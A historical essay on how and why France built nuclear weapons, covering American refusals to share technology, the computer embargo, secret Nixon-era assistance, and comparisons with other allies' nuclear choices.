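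Guy Mollet, prime minister from early 1956, at first opposed a French bomb. His defense minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, tried throughout the year to change his mind. In the Assembly's debate on Euratom on 10 July, Bourgès-Maunoury argued that unless disarmament talks succeeded, France had to own atomic weapons so that it would not have to beg for them. Egypt had not yet nationalized the Suez Canal, so his worry about depending on allies predated the crisis usually credited with changing French minds.

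At the end of October 1956 Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt. The Soviet Union threatened nuclear retaliation, and the United States pressed its allies to stop instead of backing them, so they withdrew. On 30 November the French defense ministry and the CEA signed a second agreement, covering 1957 to 1961. Under it, the CEA was to make a prototype weapon, produce enriched uranium and carry out test explosions, each when the government decided. Li counts this as the point when the Fourth Republic finally chose to develop the bomb.

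The weapons office grew much faster after Suez. It had 70 people at the end of 1955, about 190 a year later and 600 in 1957. The army began looking for a test site late in 1956 and chose Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara, the following July. Suez had less effect on the plutonium supply, because the first Marcoule reactor had started in January 1956 and the others were already on order.

Mollet still told other governments that France would not seek nuclear weapons if there was an early disarmament agreement. After the Assembly defeated him in May 1957, the CIA reported growing pressure in France for a bomb. By then the weapons office had been at work for more than two years, and the CIA report shows how well the French had kept that secret.

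### The order and the test

On 11 April 1958 Gaillard, by then prime minister, ordered the CEA and the armed forces to be ready to explode a first series of devices from the first quarter of 1960, subject to a final order from the government. De Gaulle returned to power in June and confirmed the instruction on 22 July. Reflets de la physique (2018), a French physics magazine, therefore rejects the popular view that the bomb was the project of de Gaulle and his followers alone.

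The scientists had chosen an implosion design, like Penney's. Army explosives engineers had studied implosion since the end of the war and made good progress, but the nuclear physics was harder. Until 1955 the designers believed that the plutonium would explode as soon as enough of it came together. They then found that the bomb also needed a burst of neutrons at the right instant, which Los Alamos had known for a decade and Joliot's 1939 patent had mentioned. They could not make a reliable neutron source to fit inside the plutonium, so a small team under André Chaudière built a compact accelerator that sat outside the bomb and fired neutrons in just after the implosion compressed the plutonium.

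Plutonium arrived late. The separation plant at Marcoule opened in January 1958 but delivered none to the weapons laboratory until November. The metallurgists made their first casting of more than a kilogram in June 1959, eight months before the test.

The Americans refused to supply bomb designs or highly enriched uranium for weapons, but they helped with the test. In February 1958 a French delegation spent two weeks in the United States on a mission code-named Aurora. It visited the Nevada test site, learned how to record an explosion from a distant bunker and arranged to buy American oscilloscopes and other instruments. This saved the French months of work and, by an estimate recorded at the time, millions of dollars. People involved in the test later called American help crucial, if not decisive. American data also contributed to a late decision to use less plutonium in the core. Li still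 describes the bomb as a product of self-reliance, which is fair for the plutonium and most of the design but less so for the measurements.

France exploded the device on a 100-meter tower near Reggane at 7:04 a.m. on 13 February 1960. The designers had aimed for a yield of 25,000 tons of TNT and got about 60,000, more than twice that of the first British test. The explosion contaminated a strip of desert about 150 kilometers long, and several African governments protested against the tests at Reggane.

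France took seven years and seven months to get from its plutonium plan to a test. Britain took six years and nine months from the approval of its first production reactor. The French program moved only a little more slowly than the British, even though the French had seen far less of the wartime project. France tested so much later mainly because it approved industrial plutonium production six and a half years after Britain did. American control of Congo ore contributed to that late start, but so did a wrecked economy and scientific leaders who did not want to make a bomb.

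### Weighing the causes

American refusal was nearly constant from 1943 onward, so it cannot by itself explain the timing of the French decisions. The McMahon Act had been in force for almost eight years when Mendès France called his meeting. The meeting's conclusions do not include reasons, and its date fits several explanations. France had just lost Indochina and rejected the European army, and West Germany was about to join NATO, which it did in 1955.

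The French armed forces were already asking for a bomb before defeat in Indochina showed the country's leaders how alone they could be. In March 1954, before Dien Bien Phu fell, General Paul Ely, the chief of the general staff, told his minister that nuclear strength now defined a great power. German rearmament contributed indirectly. The allies tried to make it safe by limiting everyone's plutonium, which turned a quiet question about reactors into a dispute over French independence. Soutou thinks these disputes did much to make nuclear weapons a symbol of independence for leaders who still felt the defeat of 1940.

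Britain's example influenced France in two ways. Perrin cited Britain's preference for plutonium, despite its knowledge of uranium enrichment, as evidence that the CEA had chosen well. British bombs also gave Britain a standing that France lacked. But Britain and the United States did not sign the Mutual Defence Agreement, the reward that might have tempted France most, until 3 July 1958, almost three months after Gaillard's order. De Gaulle confirmed the order nineteen days after the signing, which may have strengthened his already firm resolve.

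Officials mattered more in France than in Britain. Goldschmidt recruited Gaillard, Gaillard obtained the reactors, and Guillaumat defended them against two treaties as prime ministers changed. By the time a government had to decide about a weapon, it could have one for a modest extra effort, and refusing would have meant giving up something France had already largely paid for. The weapons division's official history naturally praises its founders, especially Guillaumat, but the sequence of events supports its account. Work on the bomb continued after Mendès France fell and a prime minister who opposed it took office.

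Suez probably had the greatest influence on timing, because it came as Mollet was changing his mind. It was also a very public example for his defense minister's argument about begging. At Suez the Americans had refused to support a French war, not to share nuclear technology, and French ministers concluded that they could not count on American protection when the two countries' interests differed. France had been under the North Atlantic Treaty's security guarantee since 1949, while Britain had not yet been covered by it when Attlee's ministers made their decisions. The guarantee did not stop the French program, and French ministers valued it less after Suez.

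### Rivalry among allies

Vaïsse (1992), in *Le choix atomique de la France (1945-1958)*, argues that competition among allies did more than the enemy's threat to make France choose the bomb. Ely's letter and Bourgès-Maunoury's speech fit this argument well, since both were about France's rank or its dependence on others. So do the disputes over the European treaties, which set France against its partners and Washington. In 1957 Britain and the United States agreed not to give France or West Germany information from their nuclear programs. De Gaulle wrote to Eisenhower in November 1959 that France had to become a nuclear power by its own means because its allies did not trust it enough to help.

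The Soviet Union also influenced France's decisions. It threatened France during the Suez crisis, and its nuclear progress and the launch of Sputnik led France to sign agreements on strategic cooperation with West Germany and Italy in 1957 and 1958. The three governments planned a shared uranium enrichment plant, and France's partners would have had some access to the bombs. Soutou explains that once Soviet warheads could reach American cities, Europeans could no longer be sure that the United States would risk a nuclear war for them. The plan's most cautious supporters hoped it would persuade the United States itself to supply weapons to Europe. In this case, doubts about the United States mattered because of the Soviet threat, so it is hard to say which came first.

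Vaïsse allows for this, writing that the choice "felt the weight of the cold war". He also thinks the Fourth Republic pursued conflicting aims: European unity, reconciliation with Germany, French rule in Algeria and the bomb. De Gaulle dealt with one conflict within weeks of taking office by stopping the nuclear talks with West Germany and Italy. Li reports that more recent scholars, including Austin Cooper in a 2022 doctoral thesis, accuse the research group Vaïsse led of defending the official French line. French governments do look better if untrustworthy allies pushed France toward the bomb than if officials advanced it without the governments noticing.

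Vaïsse's explanation is still the better guide to what French politicians said before 1957. France's rivals included Britain and West Germany, and much of the competition was about rank, so the explanation does not imply that American secrecy caused the French bomb. France would have resented British bombs even if the Americans had shared reactor designs with everyone.

### French help to Israel

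On 25 October 1956, five weeks before the CEA received instructions to make a prototype weapon, the French government decided to help Israel build a nuclear reactor and a plant to extract plutonium. The extraction plant was the more sensitive part. French companies built the reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, and Israel's bomb came out of that project.

Soutou thinks France made the decision in return for Israeli help at Suez. French, British and Israeli leaders had just met at Sèvres, outside Paris, to plan the attack on Egypt. Israel was to invade the Sinai, and Britain and France would then step in, supposedly to protect the canal but really to bring down Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, was very reluctant, and the nuclear offer helped win him over. The French Foreign Ministry strongly opposed the offer, partly because it expected American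 and Soviet protests.

De Gaulle tried to stop the help after he returned to power. He suspended French work on the extraction plant, and in February 1961 the two countries agreed that France would supervise the uranium it supplied for Dimona. His orders had limited effect. Soutou finds that French officials, scientists and companies were slow to comply and probably did not tell him everything they were doing.

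American refusal was at most a background cause of this. The immediate reason was that France wanted a war against Nasser, and it might have made the same deal even if it had been on good terms with Washington over nuclear matters. But isolation made partners more useful. France had relied on strictly limited imports of heavy water from Norway, and Israeli scientists had sold France a new process for making its own. The quarrels over the European treaties also left many French leaders sympathetic to other countries that wanted nuclear independence.

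Refusal also left the United States with no contract to invoke when France exported its own reactor technology. A state that receives secrets can be made to promise not to pass them on, as Britain did in 1958, but France had received no weapon designs and had made no such promise about its reactor technology. A contract probably would not have stopped Mollet in October 1956, because he was already hiding a war from the Americans.

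American technical help to France began in 1970, yet in 1976 France concluded the sale to Iraq of a reactor that ran on weapons-grade uranium and contracted to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium. French industry wanted the orders, and France needed to pay for its oil. The dates, from Soutou's article, make it hard to accept his more general observation that France largely stopped spreading nuclear technology once it reached an understanding with Washington. That observation would suggest that sharing restrains the country that receives it.

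## American refusals to France and the turn to secret help, 1958–1975

John Foster Dulles met de Gaulle in Paris on 5 July 1958, two days after the United States signed the agreement that opened its weapon designs to Britain. Dulles offered American warheads for French forces on the usual NATO terms, which kept them in American custody until the President released them. De Gaulle answered that France would make its own bombs and would accept American ones on its soil only under French control. In September he asked Eisenhower and Macmillan for a three-power body to settle Western strategy around the world, including when to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower declined, partly because the other allies would have objected. Changing the Atomic Energy Act could not have given de Gaulle this say over strategy, so his dispute with Washington was only partly about technology.

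The United States and France came closer to a deal on submarines. In December 1957 the Eisenhower administration told its NATO allies that it wanted to help them with nuclear propulsion, and Britain later received a complete reactor. France hoped for similar help, but Congress was wary, and in March 1959 de Gaulle withdrew the French Mediterranean fleet from NATO command. Their agreement that year gave France only enriched uranium to fuel a prototype reactor on land. French engineers had to design the reactor themselves, and the first French missile submarine did not go on patrol until 1972.

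In 1958–1959, Washington also refused to give France an inertial guidance system, which steers a missile without outside signals. *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn 2013) lists this refusal as the first step in an American embargo. Despite the embargo, the United States sold France twelve KC-135 tanker aircraft in 1962, which France's Mirage IV bombers needed to reach targets deep in the Soviet Union. James Gavin, the American ambassador in Paris, had pressed for full nuclear cooperation but got little beyond the tankers.

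Kennedy made two more offers. After Nassau he proposed to sell France Polaris missiles on terms like Britain's, but France had neither the submarines to carry them nor warheads to fit them, and de Gaulle turned him down in January 1963. That summer Kennedy suggested that the United States might help France if it signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere. France had been testing underground in the Algerian Sahara since November 1961, but it had no underground site for the much larger explosions it planned, and de Gaulle refused again. According to Mounier-Kuhn, on 1 August Kennedy made any American assistance conditional on France bringing its nuclear policy into line with the McMahon Act and integrating with NATO.

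### Why Britain qualified and France did not

In 1958 the law was reason enough to refuse France help with weapon design. Congress had limited such help to allies that had made "substantial progress", and France had not yet tested a bomb. After its first test in February 1960, France could argue that it qualified, and the remaining obstacles were mostly political.

Eisenhower was willing to share. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary, finds that he understood why the French wanted to rely less on American protection. But the National Security Council was split over nuclear cooperation with France when it met in late 1959, as the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 422d Meeting of the National Security Council* records, and proposals in 1960 to loosen the Act for France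 met opposition. Under Kennedy, some Pentagon officials wanted to help, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk resisted them.

The main American worry about helping France was West Germany. Kennedy wrote to Macmillan in May 1961 that if the United States helped France, the "likelihood that the Germans would eventually wish to acquire a nuclear weapons capability" would rise significantly. *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr 2011) finds the same fear among Eisenhower's advisers. The fear applied less to Britain, which had tested its bomb before West Germany joined NATO. Britain also put its bombers and later its Polaris submarines at NATO's disposal, while de Gaulle was removing French forces from NATO command one service at a time. So although France, like Britain, had built and tested a bomb without American designs, the United States issued a formal order against helping it.

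### The directive of April 1964

That order was National Security Action Memorandum 294 (NSAM 294), which President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, signed on 20 April 1964. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) begins by stating that US policy was to oppose nuclear forces in any additional state, except forces that a state would assign to NATO, target under NATO plans and use alone only when its supreme national interests were at stake. This exception repeats the Nassau terms, so under the directive the United States objected less to a French bomb than to one outside the alliance's plans.

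The memorandum goes on to state that, "given current French policy", the United States should not assist a French warhead or strategic delivery system. It gives no other reason. The ban covered exchanges of information, equipment sales, joint research and contacts between companies, whether direct or through third parties. Officials were to block anything reasonably likely to help the French significantly with "timing, quality or costs", and anything that would identify the United States as a major supplier. They were also not to restrict non-strategic cooperation unduly.

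Two cases that winter showed how much judgment these tests required. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, Rusk advised Bundy on a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235 under the 1959 agreement and on two proposed sales of American computers. He wanted to approve the uranium quickly because the Atomic Energy Commission thought the amount was of marginal importance to France, and he feared that the French would see a refusal as breaking a firm commitment. No agreement between governments covered the computers. He wrote that the decision on them depended largely on whether a refusal would hold the French program back enough to justify interfering with trade, and he put off his answer.

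### The computers France could not buy

Weapon designers cannot test every idea with an explosion, so they use computers to simulate explosions in small steps of time. A faster computer lets them try more designs or calculate each one in more detail. In 1964 the Control Data Corporation began delivering the CDC 6600, which was about three times as fast as the previous record holder, IBM's Stretch. IBM announced a competing machine. The CEA was interested, but Washington refused the export license in May 1965.

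Despite the refusal, the weapons designers had an American computer, a Stretch already installed at their laboratory in Limeil, southeast of Paris. Pierre Billaud, who directed Limeil from 1962 to 1966, describes using it in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé 2008). In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the American Treasury Secretary, Henry Fowler, agreed to lift the embargo for the CEA's civilian side and keep it for the weapons division. The civilian side received a CDC 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968. Since both sides belonged to the same organization, the United States had to rely largely on French good faith to keep weapons work off these machines.

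Fowler had defended the ban partly by citing the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids its members to encourage nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, two American officials who reviewed the exchange in 1975, saw "little basis" for reading the treaty that way (*Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*). They thought his real authority was NSAM 294.

### Plan Calcul

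In 1966 de Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul, a national computer program. The refused license was one of two shocks behind it. The other came in 1964, when the American company General Electric took control of Bull, France's best-known computer maker. French officials were already writing reports on the industry's weakness in 1965 and might well have produced a plan without the embargo. But the embargo connected an industrial problem to the bomb, which gave them an argument de Gaulle was bound to take seriously.

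The government merged two smaller firms into a new company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), and set up an office under the prime minister to direct the plan. Robert Galley, an engineer who had run the construction of France's uranium enrichment plant, headed the office. The plan's main goal was a range of medium-sized business computers rather than the machine France had been refused. Plans for a large scientific machine, the P4, stayed "very vague", in Mounier-Kuhn's phrase, and the most powerful model he lists, the Iris 80, was comparable to a mid-range IBM computer of the previous decade. At least one of CII's computers, the 10070, was of American origin, according to PATSTEC, a French program that preserves scientific instruments and their history.

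CII also struggled to win customers who were free to buy elsewhere. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study in the *Business History Review* based on the program's archives, concludes that the government had wanted a normal industrial business but ended up as its financier, entrepreneur and client. It calls the result a "state information technology arsenal program". In 1975 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing's government gave up on an independent CII and merged it with Honeywell-Bull, which was partly American-owned.

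In the same year the weapons division ordered another Control Data machine, the CDC 7600. Ten years after the refusal, France still could not make a substitute, partly because the embargo was so narrow. By 1969 France had 148 large computers, more than any other country except the United States, and seven of them were from Control Data's 6000 series. Banks, ministries and civilian laboratories could still buy American computers, so only the weapons designers needed a French supercomputer, and they were too small a market to support an industry. A broader embargo would have hurt France more at first, but it would also have given CII more customers.

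### What Pierrelatte cost

The largest expense that France could attribute to American refusal was the enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, in the Rhône valley. The United States would sell France enriched uranium for a submarine reactor but not for bombs. France had planned since 1956 to produce its own, and it had to pay for a plant alone after de Gaulle stopped talks with West Germany and Italy on a shared one. Pierrelatte used gaseous diffusion, the method Britain had chosen for Capenhurst, and produced its first weapons-grade uranium in 1967. Estimates of its cost run to about 5 billion francs, or $1 billion at the time.

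Comparing the cost of the Pierrelatte plant with the price of American uranium gives a rough estimate of what refusal cost France. Britain received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from the United States. In the early 1960s the American Atomic Energy Commission charged about $12 a gram for such material, so France would have paid around $90 million for the same amount, some $900 million less than it spent on the plant. That difference is an upper limit on the cost of refusal, because de Gaulle might have built the plant anyway rather than depend on American fuel for French bombs. Britain had built its own plant at Capenhurst before it began to rely on American supplies. France also gained experience at Pierrelatte that it later used to supply fuel for power stations.

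### The late hydrogen bomb

France exploded its first hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968, eight and a half years after its first atomic test. Britain had taken about five years to get from its first atomic test to its first real success with a hydrogen bomb, and China, whose Soviet advisers had left in 1960, took less than three. China's speed is a good reason to doubt that American refusal explains the French delay.

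For most of that time the French government did not make the hydrogen bomb a priority. Billaud and Journé describe a defense ministry that kept refusing to fund research on it, because the war in Algeria was expensive and the generals were content with atomic bombs for the weapons they had planned. In May 1963 de Gaulle confirmed the choice of a large atomic warhead for the submarines. He became impatient only in 1966, when he began to fear that his successors would give up. He had some reason to fear this, since that September the prime minister, Georges Pompidou, told a colleague that France would stop at whatever level it had reached by 1970, and added, "What does it matter anyway?"

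The scientists also made the mistake of spending years on designs that could produce only a little fusion energy. In June 1965, a month after Washington refused the license, the head of Limeil's fusion branch demanded all of the laboratory's computing power for a new program, which he thought would solve the problem. Billaud thought they needed a new idea rather than a better calculation, and removed him. Computer time was scarce enough to cause this quarrel, and a CDC 6600 might have prevented it. But Billaud was probably right about the physics. Michel Carayol, a young engineer at Limeil, found the basis of a working design in April 1967, six months before any CDC 6600 reached the CEA.

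Carayol's superiors hardly noticed his design. By then ministers had spent over a year threatening and replacing managers, in two cases with men who knew little nuclear physics. Billaud was not neutral about this, having lost his post in 1966, but the dates support his account. In September 1967 the weapons division put Carayol's design on the test schedule alongside two of the old, inefficient ones.

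Two weeks later the French military attaché in London brought brief hints from Sir William Cook, who had run the British hydrogen bomb work at Aldermaston. They were enough to show the French that Carayol was right. Billaud and Journé have almost no doubt that the British government approved the approach, in the hope that de Gaulle would let Britain into the European Common Market. If so, the approach failed, because de Gaulle vetoed Britain's application that November. The 1958 agreement barred Britain from passing on what it had learned from the Americans, but Cook could have relied on what Aldermaston had worked out before then. Billaud estimates that the tip saved the French only one or two months.

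The refusal to license computers probably delayed the French hydrogen bomb by months rather than years. American designs would have saved far more time, but the United States gave Britain designs only after Britain's own bomb worked. France lacked one smaller advantage that Britain had, because it had no proper means of analyzing the fallout from other countries' tests, as Billaud regretted. The supply of enriched uranium may also have mattered. Pierrelatte first produced it in the same year that Carayol had his idea, so an earlier idea might have had to wait for the uranium.

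### Nixon changes course

When Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, he admired de Gaulle and did not strongly oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. In April he ordered a study of military relations with France, including "options in the area of nuclear weapons cooperation" (National Security Council, *National Security Study Memorandum 47*, 1969). De Gaulle resigned a week later, and Pompidou succeeded him as president. In December the French armaments ministry asked the Pentagon for help with ballistic missiles. When Pompidou visited Washington in February 1970, Nixon decided "to be forthcoming".

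Nixon's officials disagreed about whether to help the French. Gerard Smith, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, not to do so because it could damage relations with West Germany and the arms talks with Moscow. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, did not want to share navigation by the stars, which would have made French missiles accurate enough to attack Soviet weapons rather than cities. Nixon finally approved what his staff called "minimal aid" in March 1971. The Americans would help make existing French missiles more reliable and discuss how to keep weapons safe from accidents, but they would not help develop new missiles.

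The French said this saved them time and money, and in 1972 they also asked for advice on smaller warheads and the next generation of missiles. Nixon allowed somewhat wider help in March 1973, including intelligence on Soviet missile defenses and ways to protect warheads against them. He went further in Iceland on 1 June, when he offered Pompidou help with the nuclear program itself and said it carried no "political price". The U.S. State Department's *France, 1973–1976* summarizes the record.

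### Negative guidance

The Atomic Energy Act still prohibited giving France weapon designs. In August 1973 Galley, who had become defense minister, discussed a way around it with Kissinger. French scientists would describe their current or planned work, and the Americans would tell them whether they were on the right path. "We can say, 'That's the wrong way,'" Kissinger said. He and Galley called this "negative guidance". Kissinger believed he did not need the consent of Congress, because no American would hand over a design. That was a generous reading of the law, since telling a designer which of two methods fails also tells him which to use. Galley wanted help with this kind of choice, between two ways of triggering a warhead.

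It is unclear when the French received such advice. Richard Ullman, a Princeton political scientist who interviewed more than 100 former officials and revealed the program in 1989, reported that they did receive it, though his sources admitted that nobody really knew what American scientists told their French colleagues over lunch. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, writes in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that the documents confirm Ullman's account. The documents show that both sides discussed the method, but at the end of 1974 a Pentagon official described Galley's new requests as "essentially dormant". In November 1975 an American official told a French official that the Act ruled out help with the trigger, according to Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975). The advice may have started under President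 Carter.

### What Washington wanted in return

The simplest reason for the change, according to Tertrais, was that the United States could not stop the French force and might as well have a stake in it. A better French force would also give Moscow more to worry about, and safety talks let the Americans learn about the French arsenal. The Americans kept the help secret because other allies might ask for the same, and because the United States had ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in Nixon's first year.

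Nixon may have meant what he said about political conditions, but Kissinger wanted something in return for American help. In September 1973, he told Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger that "the real quid pro quo is the basic orientation of French policy". He worried that the European Community would unite against the United States and thought he could use French rivalry with Britain to prevent it. He wanted to make Galley "drool" with small amounts of information while keeping control of the pace. After France and the United States fell out over the Arab–Israeli war that October, the Americans held back new help and slowed some of what they had already promised. In February 1975, as cooperation resumed, Kissinger told Schlesinger, "We have to dribble this out so we look forthcoming but maintain control".

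President Gerald Ford widened the missile help that June to include information on carrying several warheads on one missile. Approving the sale of the CDC 7600 computer was harder. Kissinger had encouraged the French to expect it, but officials cited NSAM 294 to hold up the license, and IBM complained because the government had discouraged it from pursuing a similar sale. When Giscard asked about the computer in August, Ford and Kissinger suggested they might approve it alongside "a foreign policy success".

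By May 1976 Kissinger was ready to recommend an exception to the directive. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he proposed to settle the matter after a visit by Giscard and to use it to encourage French restraint in exporting plants that extract plutonium. He wrote that a refusal might slow the French nuclear program somewhat but would not stop it, and could force the French to improvise by combining several less powerful American computers they already owned.

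## Whether refusal caused the programs

People who say that American refusal caused the British and French bombs may mean that it made the two countries want a bomb, that it made them build one alone, or that it changed how soon they got one and how much it cost. Each claim could be true without the others, and different evidence would count against each.

If refusal created the wish for a bomb, Britain and France should have started wanting one only after the United States refused to share, and other countries it refused should have wanted one too. Refusal made Britain and France build alone only if they would have accepted American help had it been offered. If refusal made their bombs later and more expensive, the delays should have come from lacking knowledge that the Americans withheld, rather than from shortages of money and labor or from domestic politics.

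Cherwell argued for an independent British bomb in 1941, and ministers approved a plutonium reactor before Congress passed the McMahon Act. This is evidence against the idea that American refusal created Britain's wish for a bomb. But Britain and France both built bombs, so their cases alone cannot show what refusal does in general. That requires a comparison with countries that the United States also refused but that stopped short of building a bomb.

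### Canada

Canada is the closest match to Britain. It had a seat on the Combined Policy Committee and housed the project's Montreal laboratory, and the McMahon Act shut it out on the same terms. It also had advantages that Britain lacked in 1945, including domestic uranium mines and a working reactor, the small experimental ZEEP at Chalk River, which started that September. The much larger NRX started in July 1947, more than three years before the first pile at Windscale. Yet in December 1945 C. D. Howe told the Canadian House of Commons that the government had no intention of making atomic bombs, and no later government changed that policy.

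Canada had the means to build a bomb. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018), a study of how American alliances affected the spread of nuclear weapons, describes a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor that Taiwan later bought from Canada. The reactor, a descendant of Canada's NRX, could have produced at least ten kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year with the fuel supplied, enough for one or two bombs.

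Canadian leaders had less reason than British leaders to want a bomb. Roosevelt had promised in 1938 that the United States would not stand idly by if another empire threatened Canada, and any American defense against Soviet bombers had to cover Canadian territory. Britain had no such promise in 1945. Canada had never been a great power, so it had no such status to lose. It also earned money by selling uranium to the American program. From 1963 to 1984 Canadian forces operated weapons with American nuclear warheads, which stayed in American custody.

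So the same law had no such effect on Canada, the country best placed to respond to it. This is strong evidence that refusal alone does not make an ally want a bomb, but weaker evidence about refusal combined with something else. Canada differed from Britain in both its protection and its ambitions, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered more. Canada also lost less when the Americans stopped sharing, because it was not trying to build weapons plants.

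### West Germany

West Germany had American protection but was still interested in nuclear weapons. As a condition of joining NATO, it promised in 1954 not to make them on its own territory. The promise did not cover making them elsewhere, which was part of the appeal of the plan with France and Italy that de Gaulle stopped in 1958.

*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) draws mainly on American policy toward West Germany from 1954 to 1969. Gerzhoy argues that an ally in danger will want its own bomb even with a guarantee of protection, because it can never be sure the protection will last. The usual view is that a guarantee reassures the ally that it doesn't need a bomb. Gerzhoy concludes that the protector must also threaten to leave unless the ally gives up its program, and promise to stay if it does. Whether this works depends on how badly the ally needs the protector's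 forces. West Germany needed them very badly, and by this account it gave way.

Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the German evidence convincing. The United States had hundreds of thousands of troops in West Germany and gave German soldiers physical access to American nuclear weapons under NATO plans, yet German leaders still wanted more reassurance. But he notes that the theory does not settle how much reassurance is enough. President Johnson's decision to drop the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet in which several allies would share control of nuclear missiles, seems to have led West German leaders to consider nuclear weapons again. Miller also asks why allies do not foresee the pressure and avoid provoking it. He suggests that the United States had no reputation for enforcing restraint until the 1970s.

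Lanoszka raises the harder objection that if fear of being abandoned makes an ally want a bomb, a threat to abandon it should strengthen that desire. Gerzhoy's theory can still hold if the ally is exposed enough, because a bomb takes years to build and the ally would be unprotected in the meantime. West Germany, with Soviet armies on its border, was that exposed, but France in 1958 was not.

The end of the Multilateral Force is the best evidence from the German case that refusing to share nuclear weapons can increase demand for them. German interest revived after the Americans withdrew this form of sharing. But Germany had been interested before the withdrawal, and American pressure contained that interest both times.

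### Sweden and Australia

Sweden is a useful case because it was neutral and had no formal security guarantee. Its defense research institute began studying atomic weapons in 1945, and in 1954 the supreme commander publicly asked for them. Sweden had low-grade uranium and was developing heavy-water reactors that could have made plutonium. The McMahon Act denied Sweden weapons information, as it did every other country.

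Sweden gradually abandoned its bomb program, mostly for domestic reasons. The governing Social Democrats were deeply divided, and in the late 1950s the government postponed a decision while allowing research on protection against nuclear attack, which partly overlapped with weapons design. Military officers began to worry that a bomb would leave less money for aircraft and ships. The United States also sold Sweden reactor technology and enriched uranium for peaceful use, which made producing its own fuel look expensive. In 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows only the five early nuclear powers to keep their nuclear weapons and commits other members not to acquire any.

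Dalton (2026) counts Sweden and Italy among the friends of the United States that explored bomb programs "from the 1960s through the 1980s" and then shelved them. It treats this outcome as a success for American nonproliferation policy. The dates fit Sweden badly, since its interest was nearly over by the start of the 1970s. American policy deserves some of the credit, but at least as much for the reactors and fuel the United States supplied as for anything it withheld. Sweden also weakens the argument that the lack of a security guarantee is enough to make a country build a bomb.

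Australia is the closest case to an ally asking for weapons, failing to get them and then trying to make them. Lanoszka records that it tried to buy tactical nuclear weapons from Britain between 1956 and 1963. When that failed, it began work toward its own nuclear capability, planned a 500-megawatt power reactor and signed a secret nuclear agreement with France. The failed purchase was not the only reason, because during the same years China tested a bomb and Britain announced that it was withdrawing its forces from Southeast Asia. Australia had also wanted the weapons before anyone turned it down, and the failure shifted its plans from buying them to building them. Domestic politics ended the effort when John Gorton, the prime minister who favored it, lost a challenge in his own party and a Labor government ratified the NPT in 1973.

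### Do guarantees reduce demand?

Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combine a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They conclude that security guarantees make the countries that receive them significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

Simple counts seem to contradict the idea that American guarantees reduce demand for nuclear weapons, but countries get guarantees because they are in danger, and countries in danger are more likely to want a bomb. By Gerzhoy's count, twelve of the 27 countries under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Lanoszka estimates that about thirty states have considered getting them since 1945 and that over half of those were aligned with the United States. These counts would look much the same if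 every guarantee had lowered demand a good deal without removing it. A statistical comparison can account for some of the effect of danger, depending on how well researchers can measure it.

Changes over time within one country are easier to interpret. Lanoszka thinks that allies judge a guarantee mainly by the American troops on their soil, and South Korea's history supports this view. South Korea began its weapons program after President Nixon withdrew troops around 1970. Jimmy Carter was elected in November 1976 after promising to remove the remaining troops, about 40,000, and within weeks the South Korean government had set up an institute to work on nuclear fuel and plutonium extraction. Carter eventually dropped his withdrawal plan.

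Of Britain and France, only France is a real exception to the general finding, because Britain had taken its main decisions before NATO existed.

### Security, domestic politics and prestige

Much of the literature on why states want nuclear weapons starts from Sagan (1996), *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, which compares three explanations. The most familiar is security. A state builds a bomb when it faces a serious military threat, especially a nuclear one, that it cannot meet in another way. The second is domestic politics, in which scientists, officers or politicians promote a program because it serves their own interests. The third is what Sagan calls norms, which in the British and French cases largely means prestige. A government may want a bomb because a modern or powerful state is supposed to have one, much as some small, poor countries run a national airline that makes no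 commercial sense. Sagan thinks each explanation fits some countries well and others badly.

In Sagan's summary, the usual security explanation is that Britain and France built bombs because they faced a growing Soviet threat and the American guarantee became less believable once the Soviet Union could strike back at the United States. That cannot be why Britain started, because the Soviet Union had no bomb in 1945. Lanoszka finds a better security motive in Britain's experience of 1940, when it faced Germany alone and under air attack. The usual explanation fits France better. In 1959 de Gaulle asked Eisenhower whether future presidents would risk American cities to keep Paris free.

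French officers had reached a similar view some years earlier, for a different reason. Eisenhower's New Look defense policy relied on nuclear weapons to make up for smaller armies. The French chief of staff concluded that only countries with their own nuclear arsenals would keep "some degree of autonomy in defense". Lanoszka adds that French leaders were disappointed when, despite this policy, the United States did not use nuclear weapons to save them in Indochina.

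Domestic politics explains much more of the French program than of the British one. French officials kept the work going as governments fell. In Britain, Quinlan finds less institutional pressure than critics supposed. The Royal Air Force was keen on the nuclear role, but the scientists at Aldermaston rarely if ever tried to drive policy.

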